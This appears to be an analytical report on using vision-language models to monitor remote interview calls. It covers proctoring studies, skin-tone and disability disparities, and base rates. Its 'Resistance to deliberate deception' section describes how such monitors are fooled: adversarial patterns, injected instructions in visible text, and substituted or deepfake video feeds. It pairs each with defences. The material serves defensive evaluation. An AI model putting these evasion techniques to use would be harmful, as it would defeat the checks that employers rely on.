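| Dutch medical students | 4,968 results in total | No significant difference |

None of the three studies assigned people to a setting at random. Candidates for the Belgian exam chose their own setting. In the Dutch comparison, all the staff-supervised computer-based exams took place at one medical school, while the remote exams monitored with Proctorio were spread over four.

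Ravesloot and colleagues conclude that remote proctoring was as effective as live supervision in preventing dishonest behaviour. Their data show that scores were similar in both settings, but this is weak support for the conclusion because similar scores could also mean that few students would have cheated anyway or that cheating was equally common in both.

Averages also hide cheating by a few people. In the orthopaedic exam, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.04 fewer correct answers among remote residents to 0.53 more. If 5% of the remote residents had cheated and each had gained 10 answers, the remote average would have risen by only 0.5. That rise fits within the interval, so the result is compatible with about 130 of the 2,571 residents having cheated successfully. Likewise, an employer could be hiring people who read from notes even if remote and in-person candidates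 get the same average rating.

### The split of 2026

Two large testing bodies ended most of their remote exams in 2026. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, stopped selling most remote bookings for its on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to test centres from March 2026. It still offers remote exams in countries without a centre, and one sustainability diploma remains remote everywhere.

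ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the limits to concern about security "as technology evolves". ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that the sophistication of cheating systems was outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, has required most people to test in person since August. Susan Krinsky, a senior LSAC executive, gives three reasons in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*: better security, fewer technical and proctoring problems, and fewer score holds, which delay results while LSAC looks into a concern. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to cheating services that targeted the remote test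 in mainland China in 2025. Exceptions include some people with disabilities and those who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a test centre. In *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, Krinsky says a human proctor will watch everyone who tests remotely in real time.

LSAC's figures on score holds come closest to a measurement. About 40% of test-takers were remote, but they accounted for most holds, so a remote test-taker was at least 1.5 times as likely as an in-person one to have a score held. The difference could reflect more cheating, more technical trouble or stricter checks on remote sessions. A hold isn't a finding of guilt, and the figures don't show how many cheaters the cameras missed.

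Other providers kept remote exams and added checks. ETS still offers its English test, the TOEFL, at home. ETS's *TOEFL iBT Test Security* describes live proctors assisted by AI, a biometric identity check before the exam, and a compulsory second camera, which the GRE also requires. *Closing the modality gap* (2026), from PSI, a testing company owned by ETS, says that differences between TOEFL results at home and at test centres have become minimal. It gives no figures, and similar results would be weak evidence for the same reasons as the equal scores in the medical exams.

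Duolingo still runs its English test remotely. Its software flags suspicious behaviour, and a human proctor then reviews the recording of every session. Duolingo considers this better than live proctoring because the reviewer can pause or slow the recording and judge the whole session. The GMAT, a business-school admission test, relies on a live remote proctor, according to *GMAT exam delivered online best practices and pretest checklist*. Digital Watch's *AI cheating drives ACCA to halt online exams* notes that another accounting body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, still allows some exams online.

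These decisions don't measure how well cameras or models detect violations. The providers face organised impersonation, leaked questions and hidden software as well as phones and notes, and they differ in how many test centres they can offer. ACCA says the vast majority of its students already used centres, so it had less to lose by ending remote exams than a provider such as Duolingo. An employer can learn more from the providers that still offer remote exams. ETS, Duolingo and GMAT all keep a person involved in every session.

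### What carries over to a vision-language model

Some of the failures were specific to the older software. The Belgian system treated noise as suspicious, and Proctorio compared each student's behaviour with the group's average, so a restless student could look abnormal without breaking any rule. The Twente reviewers saw students flagged for looking away to work out an answer on paper. A VLM that only reports whether a second person, another screen or a document is visible avoids these errors, but they would return if the employer also used it to judge whether the candidate seemed distracted or nervous. A VLM will produce different false alerts, such as mistaking a coat for a person, and the proctoring record contains no estimate of how common they are. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* warns that proctoring tools raise more false alerts for some demographic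 groups, and an operator would have to measure this disparity again for each new model.

The limits of the camera apply to every model. People can recognise a phone or a sheet of notes as well as any software can, but the Twente reviewers could not see what students held below the chest. A perfect model given the same recordings would have missed the same things, as well as most activity on the computer itself. However, software can check the thirtieth minute as carefully as the first, which the reviewers found very hard.

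If the employer's staff open only the calls with alerts, they can correct false alerts but will never find a missed violation, and better models don't solve this problem. Duolingo avoids it by reviewing everything. An employer could more cheaply add a random sample of calls without alerts, say one in twenty, and hide from the reviewer which calls the monitor flagged. The sample will turn up few violations if they are rare, and none that the camera can't show, but it gives the employer some chance of learning that the monitor has stopped working.

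Deterrence doesn't depend on the model either, as long as candidates believe it works, but that belief may not last. Scherrer and colleagues describe a study in which the number of cheaters and the benefit they gained both grew over a semester, which the study's researchers attributed to practice. Most job candidates encounter an employer's monitor only once, but they can read about it online. Few alerts in the first months therefore don't show that the monitor will keep deterring people once its blind spots are widely known.

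## Differences in error rates by skin tone, sex and disability

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of candidates. Suppose the employer's monitor wrongly flags 3% of honest candidates with lighter skin and 12% of those with darker skin. If one honest candidate in nine has darker skin, the overall false-positive rate is only 4%.

Researchers have measured such differences in older proctoring software. Tests of VLMs have found small differences in how well the models see different people, and larger problems when the models judge people by their appearance. No published test appears to compare a VLM's false alerts across groups on webcam calls.

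### How errors become unequal

Many proctoring products run a face detector and treat the candidate as absent when it finds no face. If the detector misses a face in plain view, the software wrongly reports that the candidate has left the room.

Lighting makes such misses more likely for people with darker skin. A webcam usually sets its exposure for the whole picture, so a bright window behind the candidate darkens the face. Darker skin reflects less light, so the edges of the eyes and mouth can disappear into the shadow. Compression then removes some of the faint remaining detail.

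Training data can add to the gap, because a model learns less about groups that rarely appear in it. A model can also learn unwanted associations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million pictures of people in a large web dataset used to train image models. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A model trained on such data might detect all faces equally well and still label people in these groups as suspicious more often.

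A missed face affects different candidates depending on the rule. If a detector often misses people with dark skin, a rule that the candidate must stay in view produces false alerts that dark-skinned candidates have left. Under a rule that no one else may be present, the same weakness lets a dark-skinned helper go unnoticed, whatever the candidate looks like. The employer therefore has to test each rule separately.

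### Flags at the University of Louisville

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed measurements on real exams. It uses the reports that Respondus Monitor, a widely used product, gave instructors on about 357 students in four large science and engineering courses in autumn 2020, with one exam from each course. The software flags events such as a missing face, a different person or a lost connection, then assigns each student a low, medium or high priority for review.

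A researcher used an expanded version of the six-category Fitzpatrick scale to sort the students by skin tone, based on photographs they took at the start of the exam. A second researcher classified 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same category only 47% of the time but were within one category 97.5% of the time, so the team merged the six categories into three.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
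|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin received about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags accounted for about four-fifths of that gap, which suggests that the face detector is the main cause.

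A few students with many flags can distort averages like these. One student in the study had 57 flags, which would add 1.4 to the average of a group of 41. But the three groups still differed significantly in rank-based tests, which extreme values affect much less. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority.

The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes. Black students also had more flags and higher priority scores than white students. No other pair of racial groups differed significantly on either measure.

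Men and women had similar results on almost every measure, although the software detected men's faces for slightly less of the exam. Among women, those with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as those with lighter skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with the darkest skin face the most bias, much more than men with similar skin tones.

The evidence for that comparison with men is weaker. The software detected the faces of darker-skinned women for 78% of the exam and those of lighter-skinned women for 92%, a gap of 14 points. For men the figures were 81% and 94%, a gap of 13 points. Only 17 of the men had darker skin, so a real disadvantage for them could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

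To check whether the flags reflected cheating, the team watched the 298 recordings still available. They found signs of possible cheating in 12, such as another screen, repeated glances off camera or a conversation about the exam. None of the 12 students was Black, and 10 had medium skin tones. Twelve cases are too few to show that every group cheated equally often, but they don't support the idea that darker-skinned students were flagged more often because they cheated more.

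The software was also poor at finding these 12 students. It gave 8 of them a low priority, so an instructor who opened only the medium and high cases would have seen 4. In the full sample, the software rated 65 of 358 students (18%) medium or high. If the share was the same among the 298 recordings, about 54 were rated medium or high, and only about 7% of those showed possible cheating.

Lighting may explain part of the gap. Students with darker and medium skin tones more often had light coming from behind or from the side. The team found no link between light position and flags among students overall, but backlighting could still matter for darker faces. The study also covers only one product as it was in 2020.

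Makers of proctoring software recommend extra lighting for students with darker skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that these students learn from this advice that the software treats them differently, and that the advice may add to their stress during the exam. The same objection applies to a VLM monitor that labels dark frames "unclear" and asks the candidate to switch on a light. Such a monitor may raise fewer false alerts but interrupt darker-skinned candidates more often, so the operator should also compare interruption rates between groups.

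### Matching a face is a different task

Some monitors also check the identity of the person on camera by comparing two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Face detection only has to decide whether a picture contains a face, so a system can do it easily and still fail to match the face to an old ID photo.

Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, found that Examplify, the exam software most used by US law schools, relied on a free face-recognition program called face-api.js. They tested how well it and four other programs matched identities in public collections of photographs. The table shows the false non-match rate of face-api.js, the share of same-person pairs that it failed to match.

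| Collection | Black | White | Asian | Indian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | not tested | 0.1% |
| LFWA+ (uncontrolled photographs) | 23% | 22% | 18% | 21% | not tested |
| VGGFace2 (from image searches) | 20% | 13% | 14% | 11% | not tested |

On VGGFace2, the program failed to match Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. On LFWA+, the two groups' rates were almost equal, and on MORPH-II the program did slightly worse with white people. The ranking of the groups also changed between collections for the other programs. A supplier's fairness result on one set of photographs is therefore weak evidence of how fairly the same program will work for candidates on webcams.

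The low error rates on MORPH-II involved a trade-off, because face-api.js also accepted 21% of pairs there that showed two different people, compared with 0.42% on VGGFace2. Burgess and colleagues compared the races only on failed matches, because those can get an honest student flagged. A program could look fair on that measure but still make it easier for an impostor to pass as a member of one group than of another.

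The error patterns of VLMs are different again. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept text, images, sound and video. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, correctly judging in 90.0% of cases whether two photographs showed the same person. Its accuracy was 94.5% for Black women and for white men, but 80.1% for Asian women. Gemma 3n and Phi-4 were least accurate for Indian women.

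*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared nine small open models on face matching. The most affected group varied with the model and the test, and some inaccurate models looked fair only because their error rates were similarly high for every group. The employer's three questions don't require identity matching. If the employer adds an identity check, face-matching errors should be recorded separately, so that a failed match with an old photograph doesn't count as evidence of a second person.

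### Complaints in Wisconsin and Amsterdam

According to the Associated Press' *UW-Madison disables proctoring software amid complaints*, three University of Wisconsin–Madison students complained that Honorlock, the university's proctoring product, had paused their exams because it failed to recognise their darker skin tones. The company replied that the students had been looking down or away from the webcam. The Badger Herald reports that it also said it had no data showing difficulty with particular skin colours.

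The university switched off the pause feature on March 11, 2021, without settling who was right. It kept the product, which UW-Madison's *Honorlock Information for Students* still describes as the supported proctoring tool. A missed face could no longer stop an exam, but the change didn't improve face detection.

In the Netherlands, a similar complaint led to two rulings. Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student at VU Amsterdam, took exams monitored by Proctorio software in 2020–21. She repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. The university denied discrimination, and she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body.

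In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reprints the press release explaining the ruling. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. The Institute let her rely on that general research because she could not inspect the software herself. The university had cited an external study that wasn't public and log data that didn't properly compare her with other students. The Institute gave it ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

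In October 2023, after the university had supplied evidence about the student's own exams, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes the finding that she had no more problems than other students, and that hers came from things such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university had already blamed an unstable connection at the time of the interim ruling.

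The rulings differ because general research was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which evidence about one student's exams then rebutted. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group that had criticised the university's statistics at the request of Pocornie's advisers, regretted in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that the Institute looked at her case in isolation. The Institute said its judgment doesn't rule out discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations.

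The final ruling is therefore weak evidence that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. One dark-skinned student can have an average number of problems even if dark-skinned students as a group have more problems than other students. The university would have needed to compare groups of students to find out whether they do.

The Institute did find that the university discriminated in how it handled the complaint. Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the university took seven months to deal with it, a delay the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. The Institute didn't fault the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio said, an excuse that an employer introducing a monitor today can't use.

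### Whether newer models still miss people

Newer systems seem better at finding people of every skin tone. Girrbach and colleagues tested YOLO11, a modern object detector, on photographs with demographic labels and found no systematic difference in detection by gender or race. The employer would run this kind of detector before the VLM. But YOLO11 searches for whole bodies, so it can succeed where a face detector fails, and the study did not test it on dim webcam frames.

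Elobaid's video test comes closest to a webcam call. It used videos of people reading aloud or answering questions, and asked the models what each person was doing, such as sitting, standing or waving. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 80.7% of people with the lightest skin, 83.7% with medium skin and 85.1% with the darkest skin. It was right for 85.3% of women and 82.6% of men. The other three models also had small gaps.

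With only 20 samples per group, chance could produce gaps this large. The models' answers also depended little on what the clips showed. They answered "standing" for about two-thirds of the clips or more, and when asked how much of the body was visible, Qwen 2.5 Omni answered "upper body" every time. A model that gives the same answer for everyone will show little difference between groups, even if it recognizes some groups poorly.

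The old face-detection failure is probably less common now, but it may persist in the conditions that caused it. The employer can test this by recording the same people with a lamp in front of them and with a window behind them, and asking the VLM whether the candidate is visible. The test needs people with a range of skin tones, because the same backlighting may leave one person's face easy to see and another's nearly black in the video.

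Researchers comparing error rates between groups should not use VLMs to sort people into those groups. In Elobaid's test, Qwen put 96% of the faces in one collection and nearly 100% in another into the same skin-tone category. Instead, volunteers can describe themselves, or several people can rate each photograph.

### Suspicion based on appearance

A VLM can also answer questions that older detectors couldn't, including ones it should refuse. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight VLMs 1,505 cropped photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. One question was whether the person looked suspicious in a public place, and the right answer was "cannot tell" because a face provides no evidence either way.

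On the law-enforcement questions, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 86.4% of the time, Qwen3-VL 45.7% and Llama 3.2 Vision 7.0%. Differences between groups were small by comparison. The rate of unfavourable answers differed by an average of 2.1 percentage points between races, and by 1.8 points between men and women. The main problem was that many models judged people of every group without evidence.

Other tests differ on which groups the models favour. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that five VLMs tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive ones to people with lighter skin. In a job-interview scenario in *VMDT* (2025), larger video models tended to score Black people higher than white people. An employer therefore can't predict which groups a model will favour from past results on face detection.

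None of these tests shows how a model judges the same behaviour by different people, which is what matters for an alert about a sideways glance. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) creates suitable pictures for such a test. It edits only the face in a photograph and keeps the clothes, pose and room the same, so any change in the model's answer must be due to the face.

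The questions in that test are less suitable for judging a monitor. The test requires the model to pick one of two versions of a person, for example the one it would feel more comfortable approaching, and to imitate how people might judge. A model could score badly because it can reproduce stereotypes, even if they wouldn't affect its answer to a question about a phone. The employer should show the model the edited frames one at a time and ask its own questions.

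*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) uses a different method. It gives a model a picture of several people and a word such as "thief", and records which person the model focuses on most. It then repeats the test on the same picture with other words, to separate the effect of the word from a general tendency to focus on, say, the largest person. An employer could similarly compare "Is anyone cheating?" with "Is a phone visible?" on the same frames. If the question about cheating produces more alerts for one group, the employer has another reason to ask only about objects.

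### Disability

There is much less evidence on disability. No published test appears to compare false alerts for disabled and non-disabled candidates, but some rules clearly disadvantage disabled people. Rules against looking away can penalise people who are blind or whose eyes move involuntarily, and rules against unusual movement can penalise people with tics or a tremor. Yoder-Himes and colleagues mention that students with impaired vision may sit at a different distance from the screen, which changes how much of the face the camera shows.

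The employer's rules don't cover gaze or movement, but they can still flag candidates who need help or equipment. A sign-language interpreter is a second person, a tablet that displays captions is a second screen, and a candidate with memory problems may have permission to use notes. If the monitor reports any of these, the report is correct, and a more accurate model would report them more reliably. The employer has to ask about such arrangements before the call and change that candidate's prompt. The new prompt can still ask about what is in the picture, for example "Is anyone visible other than the candidate and one interpreter?"

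According to Ohio State University's accessibility notes on Honorlock, people who use screen readers may struggle with the steps before the exam, particularly the photo ID check and the room scan. A candidate who can't see the screen may find it just as hard to follow a prompt to tilt the camera towards the desk. Honorlock also flags certain key combinations, which may include shortcuts that assistive software needs.

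A second camera gives the person on the call another device to position. According to UW-Madison's *Honorlock*, the university has not made the product's side-camera feature available, partly because of unresolved questions about accessibility, equity and privacy. An employer that requires a second camera should offer an alternative, such as a human interviewer who checks the room at the start.

### Which error rate to compare

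A monitor can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure and unequal by another. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% for both groups, but 5% of candidates in group A and 2% in group B break the rule. The table shows 1,000 calls from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a violation | 50 | 20 |
| Violations reported | 40 | 16 |
| Calls without a violation | 950 | 980 |
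| False alerts | 38 | 39 |
| Precision | 51% | 29% |

An honest candidate has the same 4% chance of a false alert in either group. But an alert about someone in group B is much less likely to be correct, because precision falls with the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *S* for sensitivity and *F* for the false-positive rate, precision is

*P* = *bS* / (*bS* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

If *S* and *F* are the same for both groups and *b* differs, *P* must differ too, unless the monitor catches nothing or never raises a false alert. To give group B the same precision as group A at the same sensitivity, the employer would have to cut group B's false-positive rate to about 1.6%. Honest candidates in group A would then be about two and a half times as likely to get a false alert as those in group B.

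Equal false-positive rates don't guarantee equal sensitivity. If image quality is worse for one group, the model has more trouble distinguishing violations from innocent behaviour in that group. A threshold that wrongly flags 4% of honest candidates in both groups might then catch 80% of violations in the group with better images and 60% in the other. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise one of these rates but not both, and would require the employer to treat candidates differently by race or sex. Better lighting or a better model can reduce both false positives and missed violations.

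The false-positive rate per call is the most important figure for the employer to compare across groups, because it is the risk that an honest candidate will be wrongly flagged. It doesn't depend on how many people in each group break the rules, which the employer can't know, and volunteers can supply calls known to contain no violations. The employer should then use staged violations to compare sensitivity, to check whether the monitor misses more violations in one group than in another. Precision matters most to the reviewer, who needs to know how far to trust an alert.

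How large a gap looks also depends on whether the employer expresses it as a difference or a ratio. In *FairLens*, Qwen2.5-VL gave unfavourable answers to hiring questions about 3.5% of the time for men and 0.8% for women. The difference was only 2.7 percentage points, but the rate for men was 4.2 times as high. On healthcare questions, Llama 3.2 Vision's rates for men and women differed by 11.8 points, but the ratio was only 1.3 because both rates were about half.

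Ratios can mislead when the counts are small. Khazaie and colleagues report that InternVL3 gave unfavourable healthcare answers nine times as often for Black people as for Asian people (0.9% against 0.1%). The model answered six questions about each of 171 Asian faces, so 0.1% is a single answer, and a second would have halved the ratio. The employer should therefore report the number of calls and false alerts in each group alongside the gap and the ratio.

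## Resistance to deliberate deception

A test on cooperative people measures a monitor's average performance across the conditions that happen to occur, but someone who wants to mislead the monitor can choose the condition in which it does worst. Suppose the employer's monitor recognises a second person in 95% of well-lit calls and 20% of dark ones, and one call in 20 is dark. Its average sensitivity is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 91%. Its sensitivity is only 20% for a candidate who knows about the weakness and picks a dark room.

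Those figures are invented, but the Twente trial suggests the same thing, since Proctorio flagged none of the six students who were trying not to get caught. Candidates can also tell each other what works, and a weakness in one model affects every call it monitors. A candidate who can't try out the monitor beforehand has to guess what will fool it, so the employer should publish its rules but not its model or prompt.

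The simplest deception is to keep a phone out of the camera's view. Laboratory studies have mostly looked instead at changes to the visible scene, misleading text and substituted video.

### Changes to the scene

A model recognises a person or a phone from visual patterns it has learned. A change that disrupts those patterns can make it miss something a human viewer would see at once. Researchers study the extreme case, in which a computer designs a printed pattern to defeat a particular model.

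Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested such patterns on six object detectors and five small VLMs. They digitally added a pattern to the person in each of 331 photographs. To exclude failures caused simply by covering part of the body, they counted only the photographs in which the model still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the pattern. The patterns defeated the VLMs in 9.2% to 57.7% of cases and the detectors in 18.2% to 78.3%. Replacing a detector with a VLM therefore doesn't necessarily make a monitor harder to fool.

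These rates partly overstate how often a call monitor would fail. A box drawn in the wrong place counts as a failure, but a monitor that only needs to detect whether a second person is visible would still raise an alert. Two of the VLMs returned no box in more than half of the cases, while the other three almost always returned one. Those three may look safer than they are, because they were prompted to locate a person, and a yes-or-no question would have made it easier for them to miss one.

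Rewording the prompt is an unreliable defence. Against the same pattern, three other wordings lowered one model's failure rate from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%, but raised another model's from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%.

Liang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and they didn't print the patterns or film them. A candidate who faces an unknown commercial model has much less access. The object detector may be an easier target, since many detectors are free to download. If it misses the helper in 62% of frames, as one detector in the study did, it passes at most 38% of those frames to the VLM. The employer's VLM also checks a full frame every 30 seconds regardless of the detector's output, which gives some protection against this.

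A candidate without access to the model can still try to deceive it with bad lighting or a blurred picture. Allowing the model to answer "unclear" defends against this, but it also interrupts honest candidates who have a dim room or a cheap webcam.

### Text that the model reads

A VLM reads text in an image as well as the operator's prompt, and it doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Text in view can act as a false label or as an instruction.

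*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes how false labels pull CLIP's encoding of an image towards the meaning of the word and away from what the picture shows. Many VLMs use CLIP to encode images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. Irrelevant text can also hurt honest candidates, since an empty box with the name of a tablet on it might cause a false alert for a second screen.

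Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested instructions in *Devil in the Lens* by placing printed text in real rooms, photographing it with smart glasses and showing the pictures to 12 VLMs. The six tasks included judging whether the way ahead was safe. Averaged over all models and tasks, the text changed the answer 27% of the time. Averages for individual models ranged from 7% to 67%, with the largest Qwen model the most susceptible. Most of the 12 models now have successors, which may resist better.

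Li and colleagues also built a filter that finds the text in a picture, has a language model rate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the pieces with high ratings. The filter reduced the attacks' average success rate from 27% to 3%. The team calls it a prototype that still needs testing against other attacks, and warns that too much blurring can remove useful detail.

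*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) compared two defences against false labels on 8,558 altered pictures and four models. One only changes the prompting, by asking the model to look for suspicious text before it answers. The other, the paper's own, replaces any text that might affect the answer with unrelated words. It does this twice, with different words, and accepts the new answer only if both versions lead to it.

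| Defence | Errors corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 19–29% | 2.3–13.0% |
| Replacing the text | 68–75% | 0.5–1.1% |

Replacing text lowers accuracy on questions that require reading, where one model kept only about 80% of its normal score. The employer is largely unaffected, because it asks whether a document is visible, not what the document says. On 9,006 recognition questions that required no reading, the method turned no right answers into wrong ones. The main drawback for the employer would be several extra model calls for each frame that contains relevant text.

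The employer can also limit the damage more cheaply. If the software accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" from the VLM, text in the room can corrupt an answer but can't change how the software handles alerts. A conventional object detector doesn't follow written instructions, so the software should save any frame in which the detector reports a phone and the VLM answers "no". Few honest candidates will have text addressed to an AI system on their walls, so the software can also send a reviewer any frame that seems to contain such text.

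### Video that doesn't come from the live camera

Virtual-camera software appears to the computer as a webcam and can supply a recording, an altered live picture or a generated scene. If the substituted video shows a tidy room with one person in it, a VLM can answer all three of the employer's questions correctly and still miss every violation. A live face swap interferes less with enforcing these rules because it can leave the rest of the room visible. It changes who appears to be on the call, so it mainly defeats the identity check.

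*MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) asked 45 models whether ordinary videos showed signs of tampering. Half of the videos were unaltered, and the rest had one second in the middle removed, repeated, rotated, masked or replaced. F1 scores ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.8 and did not correlate with model size. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67, so the lowest scores must come from models that nearly always answered "no". All of these models are now old, and detecting a one-second edit is a different problem from detecting a feed that is false throughout.

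A test from August 2026 examined whether general models can recognise fully generated video. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes recognised and the share of real clips passed as real:

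balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A model that calls every clip real has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however many fakes the test contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at about 63%, ranging from 54% on fakes generated by Seedance 2.0 to 75% on those generated by LTX. GPT-5.5 scored about 52%. It correctly identified over 99% of the real clips but only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes, depending on the prompt.

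GPT-5.5 would accept almost any substituted feed. Gemini recognised slightly more than half of the fakes, but this implies that it also rejected roughly a quarter of the real clips. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 25 of the 95 honest candidates in the employer's 100 interviews. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better when asked for a rating instead of a plain answer, ranking a fake above a real clip 62% of the time.

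These were crisis videos, not webcam calls, and both models have successors. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a call by using short clips of people talking. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake. Detectors trained for the task reached an accuracy of 98.4%, but the best one fell to 78.3% on fakes from a face-swap program left out of its training. An employer that buys such a detector should therefore expect it to lose accuracy as new programs appear.

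Human reviewers can't be relied on to correct these mistakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people five-second silent clips of a single speaker, some filmed in the style of a webcam call. Participants recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, a balanced accuracy of 64%. Nine specialised detectors rated the fake as more likely to be fake than the real clip in 44% to 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers on a real call may do better because they have more time and can hear the speaker.

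### Checks outside the model

A better prompt can change how the model interprets a picture, but it can't show whether the picture comes from the candidate's room. In the crisis-video test, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 63.4% with a plain question and 63.1% with a detailed list of things to examine. The same change of prompt raised the share of fakes that a very small Qwen model labeled as generated from 20% to 98%, but mostly because the model became more likely to label any video as generated. The employer can learn more by testing the camera itself or asking the candidate for something that a prepared video can't contain.

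A device check looks for signs that the camera is software. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), by Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at the identity-verification company Verigram, describes a model trained on how cameras respond when a web page asks them to change their settings. The data covered 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The check rejected 14.6% of genuine users when the threshold was set to miss 10% of attacks, and 68.3% when it was set to miss 1%. The paper reports that more training data noticeably improved these results, but gives no figures.

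Some people also use virtual cameras for innocent reasons, such as using a phone as a webcam, so the employer needs to ban them before checking for them. The check detects only virtual-camera software, so it misses video inserted later in the connection and a physical camera filming a screen. A skilled attacker might also falsify the responses.

An unpredictable request, such as asking the candidate to turn their head, defeats a simple recording because the person in it can't respond. It can also expose a live face swap, which may show faults when the face moves. Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), using 108 live sessions with six people and two face-swap programs. When people sat still, an existing detector rated an attack as more likely to be fake than a genuine session in 87.8% of pairs. This rose to 98.8% when they performed a series of random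 actions.

The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few people, the true rates could be quite different. Some kinds of request did not clearly improve detection, and one made it worse against one of the programs, so the employer should retest its requests as the programs change. Actions also took about a second longer to complete in the attacks, but a slow connection could delay an honest candidate just as much.

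The employer can combine the device check with the requests. The table uses the error rates from the two studies and assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which may not be true in practice.

| Policy | Substituted feeds missed | Honest candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Device check alone | 10% | 14.6% |
| Requests alone | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Reject if either check fails | 0.3% | 24% |
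| Reject only if both fail | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Rejecting anyone who fails either check would turn away almost a quarter of honest candidates. For ordinary interviews, it makes more sense to make the requests only after a failed device check, and to bring in a person only if the candidate fails those too. This misses more substituted feeds, but it spares most candidates the interruption. Candidates who can't perform a requested action because of a disability need an alternative.

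For checking compliance with the employer's own rules, asking the candidate to show a randomly chosen part of the room may be more useful than asking for a head movement, because it checks the room as well as whether the video is live. A second camera also makes deception harder, because a false feed would have to match the other view whenever the candidate moves. No published test appears to measure how much either method helps against people trying to deceive a monitor. The candidate also controls both cameras, and can put a phone or notes back on the desk once the request is over.

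None of these checks detects help that stays out of view. A candidate can use a genuine camera, respond to every request and still get answers from someone in another room through a hidden earpiece.

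## Acting on an alert: base rates and human review

How an employer should respond to an alert depends on how likely the alert is to be correct. Half of the alerts in the example of 100 interviews were correct, but the share can be much lower.

### Ten thousand calls

Suppose an employer uses a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to monitor 10,000 calls. The table shows the results if 2% of the calls contain a violation and if 0.2% do.

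| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a violation | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Calls without a violation | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| False alerts | 490 | 499 |
| Precision | 27% | 3.5% |

The monitor performs equally well in both columns, and it raises nearly the same number of false alerts because almost all calls are clean at either base rate. But about one alert in four is correct at the higher base rate, compared with about one in 29 at the lower.

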